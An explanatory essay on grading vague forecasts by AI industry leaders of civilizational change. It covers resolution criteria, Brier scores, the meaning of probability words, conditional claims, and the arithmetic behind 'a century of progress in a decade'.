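# Scoring vague predictions of civilizational-scale change made by technology leaders

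## What the claims say and what is needed to score them

People who build or sell a new technology often predict that it will change civilization as a whole. Promoters of electricity, computers, nanotechnology and the internet all made such predictions, and the heads of the large AI companies make them now. Scoring such a prediction means deciding what would have to happen for it to count as right, then comparing that with what did happen. The first step is the hard one, because these predictions tend to lack a unit of measurement and sometimes lack a date.

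### Four recent examples

The best-known recent example comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecast a "compressed 21st century", meaning "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". The forecast covers biology and medicine, and the 5-10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists (roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks).

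*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the broader claim that once AI can stand in for human researchers, it will probably drive "a century of technological progress in a decade", measured by the pace of the last hundred years. To illustrate this, the paper replays history from 1925 at ten times its real speed, so that people first walk on the moon in mid-1929 and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

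The two forecasts sound alike, but either could be wrong while the other is right. If medicine made no progress for the whole decade while mathematics and computer science advanced rapidly, Amodei would be wrong, but MacAskill and Moorhouse could still be right. They count average progress across all fields and say explicitly that a century's worth could arrive with no advance in medicine.

In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, put the effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board) at "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster". He multiplied the two tens to get a hundred and said that was probably an underestimate. But the impact of the Industrial Revolution has no agreed unit. Income per person, life expectancy and the share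 of people living in cities would each give a different figure to multiply by ten.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has compared AI to more than one earlier technology. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he wrote that it might resemble the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy until people stopped thinking about it. Sixteen months later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, saying "This is happening again with AI." It gives electrification part of the credit for about 23 extra years of average lifespan and about 50 percent more real income by the end of the century, but cites no source for either figure. The income figure also depends heavily on the measure, since US output per person, after inflation, more than quadrupled between the 1920s and 2000. A grader who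 took the comparison literally would not know whether AI has to raise incomes by half or by several times that.

### Why anyone would score them

Companies use these forecasts to argue for spending and for laws. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) described OpenAI's ambition to build far more computing infrastructure and tied the payoff to AI keeping to "the trajectory that we think it will". In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI argued that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" because superintelligence (AI that outperforms the smartest humans) is approaching. According to Goldman (2026), the changes that OpenAI wants people to consider range from the tax system to the length of the workday. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, interpreted the same document in light of the company's coming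 stock market listing and the hype it has to live up to. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his peers are "way too certain" and that fundraising may lie behind some of the messaging. It is harder to establish how far such forecasts have shifted money or legislation than to show that companies use them as arguments.

Predictions are made more often than they are checked. A bold one makes news on the day, but no one has to revisit it ten years later. The wording often makes checking difficult too. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen. On that reading, the due date falls between early 2030 and mid-2038, but Altman added that it might take longer, so there is no date on which the prediction could be scored as wrong.

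### What a scorable prediction contains

A prediction that anyone can score has a measure, a threshold, a start date, an end date and a probability. The following invented example has all five.

> There is a 60 percent chance that the official age-adjusted US cancer death rate will be at least 40 percent lower in 2036 than in 2026.

Once the 2036 figures are out, two strangers could grade that sentence and agree, without asking the forecaster what it meant. The four real claims look like this beside it:

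| Source | Measure | Threshold | Start | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer example | Age-adjusted death rate | 40 percent lower by 2036 | 2026 | 60 percent |
| Amodei | Progress in biology and medicine | 50–100 years' worth in 5–10 years | Arrival of powerful AI | "my guess" |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technological progress overall | 100 years' worth in 10 | AI that can replace human researchers | "more likely than not" |
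| Hassabis, in McDowell | "Impact" | 10 times the Industrial Revolution, 10 times faster | AGI, which he expects around 2030 | None |
| Altman and Pachocki | None for AI | Comparable to electricity | "soon" | None |

The claims by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to being scorable. Both require a way to count "years of progress", which is much harder than counting deaths, and both measure time from an event that people could argue about for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest addressing the second problem by agreeing in advance on a "trigger point", such as the moment when AI has automated 50 percent of the labour of machine learning researchers. Someone would still have to measure that percentage, but any dispute would then be about a number.

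A date alone does not make a prediction much easier to score. Altman and Pachocki write that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, which a reader could take to mean 10 percent or 70. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman has also said the cognitive capacity inside data centers may exceed the human capacity outside them by late 2028, but cognitive capacity has no standard unit. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that robots able to do "tasks in the real world" may arrive in 2027. Welding robots in car factories have done that for decades, so the grader has to add a condition, such as that the tasks be household or unfamiliar ones, and the prediction being scored is then partly the grader's own. The word "may" also makes these predictions harder to score, because it is consistent with every outcome.

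Some of Altman's predictions are specific. In *Three Observations* he states that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That claim has a measure, a rate and a period, and lacks only a probability. It can be tested against his own example, a 150-fold drop in the price per token (the unit of text for which AI companies charge) between early 2023 and mid-2024. A tenfold annual fall would have produced a drop of roughly 20 to 30 times over that period, so either the rule understates the decline or the example is unusually favourable. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that in a decade everyone on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today, a claim that is hard to even begin to check.

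### The terms a grader needs

*Resolution criteria* are the written conditions under which a prediction counts as true or false. Hassabis has proposed something close to this for AGI. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, discusses training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a good start, but full criteria would also name the judges, limit the hints in the prompt and describe how to keep later physics out of the training data. Passing the test would also settle only whether AGI had arrived, not whether it had ten times the impact of anything.

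*Operationalization* means turning a vague claim into quantities, thresholds and dates that people can check. It nearly always involves a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Amodei's forecast includes a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years, and he concedes in a note that people might not be able to tell within the forecast's 5 to 10 years whether it had happened. A proxy such as a blood marker of aging could be checked sooner, but a drug could improve the marker without lengthening anyone's life.

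The usual proxy for technological progress across a whole economy is *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, and extra machines and buildings account for one percentage point and extra hours of work for another, TFP growth is the remaining 1 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes every error in the other figures. Hassabis says he is "a little bit astounded" by economists who ask where AI shows up in gross domestic product (GDP). He may be right that GDP would miss much of AI's effect. The standard worry is that it would miss much of the benefit of a cheap cure for an expensive disease. But anyone who rejects the economists' proxy still has to offer another.

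The *baseline rate* is the rate of change expected without the predicted acceleration. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for the last few decades. Ten more years at that pace would lower them by about 18 percent, so someone who predicts that AI will cut them by 15 percent by 2036 is predicting a slight slowdown. The 40 percent fall in the example above would require a decline of about 5 percent a year.

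A *base rate* is the share of comparable cases in which an event happened. Regulators eventually approve roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials, so 10 percent is a sensible first estimate for a new drug if one knows nothing else about it. Good reasons can then raise or lower the estimate. Comparable cases are hard to choose for civilizational claims, because the estimate depends on whether one compares a new technology with all those whose makers promised a revolution or only with the much smaller number that produced one.

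*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten predictions a 70 percent chance and seven come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration cannot be judged from a single prediction.

The *Brier score* puts a number on the accuracy of probabilities. For each prediction, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and then average over all the predictions. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives three events chances of 90, 70 and 20 percent, and only the first happens:

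- 90 percent, happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 70 percent, did not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- 20 percent, did not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Saying 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. An enthusiast who gave all three events 95 percent would have scored 0.60, nearly all of it from the two misses. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so it matters what probability a phrase like "more likely than not" stands for. If MacAskill and Moorhouse meant 51 percent and the century of progress fails to arrive, their score for that prediction is 0.26. If they meant 90 percent, it is 0.81.

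### Three things a grade can mean

If the decade after powerful AI arrives brings 40 years' worth of progress, was the forecast of a century of progress in a decade a good one?

As a statement of fact, it was false by a wide margin. Grading a claim in this first sense requires only the resolution criteria and the outcome.

A grader can also ask whether the forecast was more accurate than the rival views of its time. Suppose a forecaster predicted 100 years' worth of progress, most people expected an ordinary ten, and the result was 40. The forecaster overshot by a factor of 2.5 while the others fell short by a factor of 4, so the forecaster was closer by ratio. But the others were closer in years, missing by 30 rather than 60. Ratios suit a claim about speed, and differences suit a claim about how much will exist at the end. A grader has to pick one before knowing the outcome. Amodei seems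 to want a comparison of this sort, as he hopes that his guesses "capture the flavor of what will happen" even if most of the details turn out wrong. That is a reasonable request when judging whose forecast was more accurate overall, but it is no defence when judging whether the details were true.

One correct prediction is weak evidence that the speaker's next one deserves belief. If an investor gives each of ten new technologies a 90 percent chance of causing a revolution, and only one does, the investor was right about that one, perhaps when respected commentators dismissed it. But the investor's Brier score over all ten is 0.73 (lower is better). Someone who gave each technology a 10 percent chance would have no notable success to cite, but would have scored 0.09.

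## Choosing the predictions and fixing what each one said

An investor who was right about one technology in ten would look prescient to anyone who heard only about that one. Most collections of old predictions mislead in the same way, because they consist of the predictions people still quote. A grader therefore has to decide which predictions to collect before working out what each one claimed.

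### Which predictions to collect

People remember predictions that turned out strikingly right or absurdly wrong. Suppose experts made 1,000 predictions about some technology and 200 came true, and an anthologist printed the ten most impressive successes and the ten funniest failures. A grader working from the anthology would find a success rate of 50 percent instead of 20, and would get the same result whatever the true rate was. The anthology also leaves out dull cases, such as a prediction that came half true or came true 15 years late, so it is little use for judging timing.

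Some of the famous lines are probably not genuine. Popular books credit Charles Duell, who ran the US patent office around 1900, with saying that everything that can be invented has been invented. Nobody has traced the remark to him, and in 1902 he predicted nearly the opposite, that the new century's inventions would far surpass all earlier ones. Researchers also repeat unsourced quotations. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) introduces its discussion of prediction types with "There will never be a bigger plane built", which it credits to a Boeing engineer talking about a ten-passenger aircraft, without giving a name, date or source. A quotation belongs in the sample only if the grader can find it in a document from the time.

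Forecasters also do some of the selecting. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, quotes the writer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists. Luu found that the poor predictors often cited a few past predictions that were accurate, or sounded vaguely like something accurate, to promote new ones.

The easiest way to avoid cherry-picking is to score every prediction in one text. The grader then knows how many there were, and anyone can check the count. But the text may be famous because some of its predictions came true, and predictions in one text tend to be right or wrong together. Nearly all the medical advances predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* depend on the arrival of powerful AI, so seven failed predictions there could come from one mistake about that arrival.

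Using all of one author's texts captures predictions the author later dropped and shows whether the predicted dates are pushed back from year to year. It requires far more reading and a rule for counting repeated predictions, since an executive who makes the same forecast in 20 interviews has made one prediction. It also doesn't remove the bias in selecting the author, who is often chosen because of one early success.

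The best protection against hindsight is to fix the list of predictors beforehand, using a rule that ignores how their predictions turned out. The rule might select the heads of the five AI companies that spent the most on computing in 2025, or everyone a particular newspaper quoted about electricity in 1900. A rule like the newspaper one also brings in people who expected little to change, and scorers need them to tell whether the enthusiasts did better. A systematic literature search, like the one behind Armstrong and Sotala's 257 AI predictions, covers more predictions but finds only published ones.

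Even a sensible rule for choosing forecasters can determine the result. Sempere notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, is relatively bullish about AI transforming technology, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a survey on existential risk were more bearish, although both groups consisted of good short-term forecasters. For people who are still making predictions, the safest plan is probably to fix the list of authors and then read everything each of them published between two set dates.

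### The six parts of a claim

The next step is parsing, which means splitting each claim into its subject, size, deadline, condition, scope and confidence. The subject is the thing that is supposed to change, and the scope is the set of fields, places or people in which it changes. Amodei's forecast of a "compressed 21st century" comes apart like this:

| Part | Question for the grader | Amodei's claim |
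|---|---|---|
| Subject | What changes? | The pace of progress |
| Size | By how much? | 50–100 years' worth |
| Deadline | By when? | 5–10 years after the start |
| Condition | What has to happen first? | Powerful AI exists |
| Scope | In which fields and places? | Biology and medicine, including neuroscience; no place given |
| Confidence | How sure is the speaker? | "my guess", "my basic prediction" |

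When a part is missing or vague, the grader has to fill it in and can easily change the claim. Armstrong and Sotala advise looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could test, without strengthening or weakening the original. Their own example shows how hard this is. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence (roughly, a true statement that the machine's formal rules cannot prove). Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the prediction that self-reference will cause problems that programmers have to deal with. As they say, that version is testable and more likely to be true, but it is also much weaker. A grader who used it would give Lucas credit for something he did not claim.

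Making a vague prediction more precise can also narrow it. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observes that people will say AIs "will be as smart as PhDs" but not that an AI will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, because the exam claim could be proved wrong. The exam claim is easier to grade, but a system could pass the exam and still be a poor researcher. The grader should therefore keep the original wording beside the more precise version so readers can see what changed.

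### Amodei's claim in full

The prediction gives ranges for both the amount of progress and the deadline, so it allows speed-up ratios from 5 (50 years of progress in 10) to 20 (100 years in 5). Amodei's reasoning supports a ratio of about 10. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent, which gives 50 years of progress in 5 or 100 in 10. A grader who accepts a ratio of 5 therefore requires only half the speed-up his argument implies.

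He also does not expect the progress to come evenly. He is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in one, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. If he is right about this delay, disappointing progress by the halfway point would be evidence against the forecast but would not refute it.

The starting date matters even more. In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* said it could be one or two years away or considerably further out. *Policy on the AI Exponential* was firmer that June, saying powerful AI is likely if scaling laws (the steady improvement of models as computing power grows) hold for "only a year or two longer". So on his own account, the period covered by his prediction had not begun by mid-2026.

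He may also want to delay it. In September 2026 he argued that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time well, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). If critical capability means roughly the same thing as powerful AI, a slowdown of that length would push back the due date of his medical forecast as well:

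| Powerful AI arrives | Five years later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 (his June 2026 estimate) | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 | Mid-2037 to mid-2038 |
| Mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the same, plus a slowdown of one or two years) | Mid-2033 to mid-2035 | Mid-2038 to mid-2040 |
| Never | No date | No date |

A grader who reads the claim as a hundred years in five can mark it false at the dates in the middle column. A grader whose reading allows ten years can mark it true earlier, but cannot mark it false until the dates in the last column.

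The grading date also depends on what counts as progress. Major discoveries may take years to count, because people do not always recognize them at first. According to Amodei, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. If the grader counts patients who survive cancer for five years, the grader must wait another five years after the window closes for the last patients' results. If the benefits have to reach everyone, the forecast is less ambitious than it sounds, because Amodei expects perhaps half of them to reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years.

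The essay also lists specific outcomes, including the end of most cancer and a doubled lifespan. Amodei says the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology", and it does not quite match the main claim. He suggests cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more. At the current decline of about 2 percent a year, a century of progress would lower the death rate by about 87 percent, and a 95 percent drop would take nearly 150 years. The promised century of progress could therefore happen without cancer deaths falling by 95 percent, so the list needs to be graded separately.

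Other passages are not predictions. Amodei calls economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world a "dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default, so counting it as a failed forecast would misrepresent him.

### Claims that depend on a condition

A claim of the form "if A happens, B will follow" is wrong only if A happens without B. If A never happens, the claim is neither right nor wrong. Armstrong and Sotala treat such claims as valid predictions, and they are, because they tell people what to expect if A happens. But a forecaster who makes only conditional predictions whose conditions are never met will never be wrong.

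A vague condition makes a prediction harder to score than an unlikely one does. Parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI are fairly easy to check, such as whether a system can use a mouse and keyboard. But the comparison with Nobel Prize winners leaves open how many fields count as "most" and who does the comparing. Suppose that in 2037 biology has made 30 years' worth of progress since 2027. Knowing this, a critic could choose 2027 as the year powerful AI arrived and say the forecast failed, while a defender could choose 2034 and say the forecast has seven years left.

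The simplest precaution is to agree on a trigger in advance and have someone use it to rule on the condition before the outcome is known. One candidate is MacAskill and Moorhouse's 50 percent automation of machine learning research. A single trigger may fit the concept poorly, though. Sempere reports that a colleague knows of at least five operational definitions of "human-level AGI", and he recommends asking several overlapping questions. The grader can then give a separate result for each trigger. If the forecast fails under all of them, the argument about definitions no longer matters. Sempere admits that forecasting several near-identical questions is dull and takes extra work.

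Another option is to turn the conditional claim into an unconditional one by multiplying probabilities. Say a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2028, and a 40 percent chance that, if it does, biology makes at least 50 years' worth of progress in the following ten years. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. We can calculate a Brier score for that forecast by the end of 2038 whether or not powerful AI arrives. But if it doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, the score won't measure how well the forecaster understood biology, so the AI's arrival and the progress that follows still need separate entries.

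Where the forecaster gave no probabilities, the grader can at least set an expiry date. If a claim's condition has not been met by then, the grader records the claim as untested and includes the number of untested claims in the final tally. If 15 of a person's 20 predictions are untested, readers should know that when they judge the other five.

Some conditional claims cannot be scored. Sempere gives the example of a forecast that reveals a high risk, which people then act to reduce. The forecaster could have asked how likely the disaster was if nobody acted, but once people have acted, no one can observe whether it would have happened.

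### What "likely" and "could" mean to readers

Confidence is the part of a prediction that forecasters most often express only in words. Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the classic warning about this. In 1951, an estimate by the CIA and other US agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

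Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6. He left out "could", "may" and "might", which mean only that something is neither certain nor impossible. Some colleagues laughed at the scheme, and he gave up on having it printed in every estimate.

At around the same time, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of them put it within 10 points of the most common answer. These are some of the analysts' answers:

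| Expression | Most common answer (percent) | Share of analysts within 10 points (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99 |
| Probably | 75 | 90 |
| Likely | 70 | 83 |
| May | 50 | 73 |
| Might | 50 | 66 |
| Could | 50 | 60 |
| Possibly | 50 | 53 |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49 |

"Likely" therefore has a usable range of 60 to 80 percent, while "could" and "possibly" have none. The 50s in the table are less informative than they look because Wark recorded each range as its midpoint. An answer of 10 to 90 percent for "possibly" became 50. Policy officers tended to give lower figures than analysts, which suggests that readers discount what writers tell them. The respondents were professionals who handled such phrases at work, and the public may well agree less about what they mean.

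Other vague words were no clearer. A third of the respondents refused to put any number on a "significant" portion, and the most common answer from the rest was 20 to 50 percent. That range helps only a little in interpreting Altman and Pachocki's "significant fraction" of research. For "next few years", the answers were split among two to three years, two to four, and two to five.

Later experiments suggest that publishing a scale is not enough to make readers interpret the words as defined. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90 percent. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a chance a good deal lower than that. Printing the number beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definition.

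Some of the vagueness is intentional. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe vague statements of probability in national security as "both common and deliberate". Leaders may exaggerate their confidence to win political debates or their hesitancy to avoid responsibility, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. A grader cannot tell from a sentence whether either motive lay behind it, and does not need to. Instead, the grader scores a word like "likely" at both ends of its range, 60% and 80%. If the event happens, the Brier score lies between 0.04 and 0.16, and if it does not, between 0.36 and 0.64. A bare "could" gets no score, so the speaker gets no credit if the event happens.

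### The clairvoyance test

A parsed claim can still be ambiguous. As a quick check, decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, including every measurement anyone will make, but cannot read the forecaster's mind. The claim passes if the clairvoyant could settle it without asking what the forecaster meant. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis (the formal study of choices under uncertainty), called this the clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988).

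"AI will eliminate most cancer" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether "most" refers to cases, deaths or types of cancer, and how to tell AI's contribution from everyone else's. Predictions about numbers can fail too. Sempere discusses the amount of computation that a dollar buys, which is ambiguous because computers can do arithmetic at 64, 16 or 8 bits of precision, and a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two. The real cost per operation can also be hard to state. The AI company Inflection, for example, raised money from Nvidia and Microsoft and then paid it back to them for chips and data centers.

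Amodei's central claim fails for a more fundamental reason, because it compares what will happen with "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 years. If powerful AI arrives, that unaided research will never take place, and even a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen doesn't know what would have happened otherwise. Amodei suggests some stand-ins that the clairvoyant could measure against, such as the achievements of the 20th century, the trend of the early 21st, or the equivalent of "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" (CAR-T is a cancer treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells), but they might not all lead to the same answer.

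## Turning "a century in a decade" into a number

Amodei's stand-ins for a century of biology can give conflicting results because "a century of progress" is not yet a quantity. A grader can make it one with the *speed-up ratio*, which is the observed rate of change on some metric divided by the baseline rate or, equivalently, the years' worth of progress achieved divided by the years it took. A century in a decade is 100 / 10, or a ratio of 10. The hard part is deciding what counts as one year's worth of progress. A grader can measure it in growth rates, levels or discoveries, and the same ten years can score very differently on each.

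### Growth rates

Suppose TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year. Over a century it multiplies by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. To fit that into ten years, TFP has to grow by about 10.5 percent a year.

Income per person usually grows faster than TFP, because workers also get more equipment. Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* reports that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. A century at that rate multiplies income by 7.2, and the same increase in ten years requires growth of about 22 percent a year. US GDP per person, which Amodei cites as about $75,000, would then reach about $540,000 after ten years.

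A decade of 10.5 percent annual growth therefore equals a century's growth in TFP, but only about half a century's growth in income. Both measures have faults, but even with perfect data the grader would have to say which one the claim is about.

The required rates are slightly more than ten times the baseline because growth compounds. To avoid small errors from this, a grader can count the years directly:

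> years' worth of progress = ln(end value / start value) / ln(1 + baseline rate)

If TFP rises by 50 percent in a decade and the baseline is 1 percent a year, the decade produces about 41 years' worth of baseline growth (0.405 / 0.00995), a speed-up ratio of 4.1.

### Levels

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei as saying that life expectancy rose "almost 2x" in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75, so it is "on trend" for the compressed 21st century to "double it again to 150". In January 2025, he called a doubling of the human lifespan "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

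Amodei is treating a century of progress as a multiplication. But the same century also added 35 years, and adding another 35 would bring life expectancy to 110. The two readings score possible outcomes like this, starting from 75:

| Life expectancy after ten years | Years' worth of progress, by multiplication | Years' worth of progress, by addition |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 20 | 29 |
| 110 | 61 | 100 |
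| 150 | 110 | 214 |

If life expectancy reached 110, a grader who adds would record a full century in a decade, and one who multiplies would record about 60 percent of one. The addition column also shows how much Amodei is predicting. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) uses a slower worldwide average for the 20th century, a gain of a quarter of a year per year. At that pace life expectancy reaches 91 in 2100 and passes 150 around the middle of the 24th century, so getting there in ten years would be a speed-up of about 30. (The article considers 150 "almost certainly a fantasy" in any case.)

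Addition probably describes the past better. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen in a nearly straight line for 160 years, by almost three months a year. Amodei concedes that slowing aging is a different problem from preventing childhood deaths, which produced much of the earlier gain, but says he is willing to extrapolate the trend anyway. That defence doesn't help him choose between 110 and 150, because both figures extrapolate from the same two numbers.

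The result also depends on the starting figure. Peter Attia MD, a medical website, puts US life expectancy at the beginning of the 20th century at about 47. A rise from 47 to 75 is 28 years, or about 60 percent. Repeating the percentage increase gives 120, while adding another 28 years gives 103.

For other measures, addition works badly. If the 2 percent annual fall in cancer death rates meant 2 percent of today's level each year, the rates would reach zero in 50 years, and a century's worth of progress would be impossible. With income, addition makes the claim far too easy to meet. A century of 2 percent growth raises income from $10,000 to $72,000, and adding another $62,000 in ten years requires growth of only 6.4 percent a year. A sensible rule is to use whichever form fits each measure's historical record.

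### Lists

The third method is to count discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* opens its argument with a three-part list of developments between 1925 and 2025. The scientific part includes quantum theory, the structure of DNA and game theory. The technological part runs from assault rifles and penicillin to GPS and deep learning. The political and philosophical part includes decolonisation, second-wave feminism, the spread of fascism and population ethics.

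The technological part of the list has 28 entries when split at the commas, or about three per decade. By this measure, a century in a decade means about 28 new technologies of comparable importance. A list can include developments that growth figures measure poorly, such as the atomic bomb, which changed the world but did little for productivity.

But the count depends on how finely someone divides history. Digital computers, cell phones, the internet and social media are four entries here and could as easily be one. In a note, the same paper lists the most consequential intellectual developments of the last thousand years, including calculus, the printing press and Protestantism. That list has only 16 entries because MacAskill and Moorhouse used a stricter standard, not because the millennium was less inventive than a single century. A grader who compared new inventions with the millennium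 list would be much harder to satisfy.

Some entries also belong to an earlier period. German factories were making synthetic fertiliser before the First World War, and armies used chemical weapons during it. If a technology counts when it spreads, inventions that predate powerful AI could help fill the decade's quota.

Someone other than the forecaster or a known critic should decide what is comparable. One workable method is to show specialists pairs of discoveries, one from the reference century and one from the decade being graded, and ask which matters more. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen did something like this in 2018, when they asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from different decades. Pairwise judgments are easier than scoring each discovery out of ten, but they still favour old discoveries, whose consequences are better known. Specialists can also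 only compare discoveries within their own field, so this method can't settle whether GPS matters more than oral contraceptives.

### Why a tenfold speed-up takes 600 times the research

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate their claim with the list, but calculate with TFP how much more research it would take to get a century's growth in a decade. Ten times as much is not enough, for two reasons.

One is *fishing out*, in which researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ideas take more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930, while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes their finding that keeping up Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025)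 cites the same work for the estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

The other is *stepping on toes*. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number does not double their output.

The model puts both effects into an *idea production function*, an equation that relates research effort to the growth of technology. The notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* give it as:

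> growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort (the effective number of researchers) and α is a constant. The exponent λ represents stepping on toes and is set at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers do only about 32 times as much work. The exponent β represents fishing out and is set at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort makes technology grow only about a fifth as fast. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues.

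The 600-fold figure then takes four steps.

1. **Find the normal growth rate.** Growth stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, so the normal rate is 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent.
2. **Jump to ten times that rate.** At the start of the decade A has not changed yet, so S^0.75 has to rise tenfold. That takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times the research effort.
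3. **Stay there.** Technology is now growing by 12.5 percent a year and using up easy ideas ten times as fast, so effort has to grow ten times as fast as well, by 40 percent a year. Over ten years that multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29.
4. **Multiply.** 21.5 × 29 is about 620.

The answer depends on λ but not on β, because fishing out slows the normal path and the fast one in the same proportion. If researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1), the answer would be about 290. If duplication were worse (λ = 0.5), it would be about 2,900. The required effort also rises steeply with the ratio. Getting 50 years' worth of progress in a decade, the easiest version of Amodei's claim, takes about 53 times the effort by the same method.

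Research effort is unlikely to jump 21-fold overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that without the jump, effort has to roughly double every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade. But under their equation, doubling every year yields only about 80 years' worth of progress. A full century requires smooth growth of about 120 percent a year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. So 600 is best read as a minimum.

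The difference hardly affects their conclusion, because they expect so much more progress. In their conservative scenario, AI matches humanity's total research effort just as companies run out of power for larger training runs. Better algorithms and more chips for running the models still multiply AI research effort by five each year, or by ten million over the decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. The weak point is more likely to be the assumption that AI can replace everything human researchers do.

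### Which baseline

The model's normal growth rate is 1.25 percent a year. A grader could instead use the slower trend of recent years or expert forecasts. US TFP grew by roughly 0.5 percent a year in the 15 years before the pandemic. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who reworked his estimate and got 0.7. The table adds each forecast to the recent trend. The last column assumes that TFP actually grows by 6 percent a year for ten years.

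| Baseline | Normal TFP growth (percent a year) | Growth needed for a century in a decade (percent a year) | Years' worth of progress if TFP grows 6 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last century, as in the model | 1.25 | 13.2 | 47 |
| Recent trend | 0.5 | 5.1 | 117 |
| Recent trend plus Acemoglu's forecast | 0.6 | 6.2 | 97 |
| Recent trend plus Aghion and Bunel's forecast | 1.2 | 12.7 | 49 |

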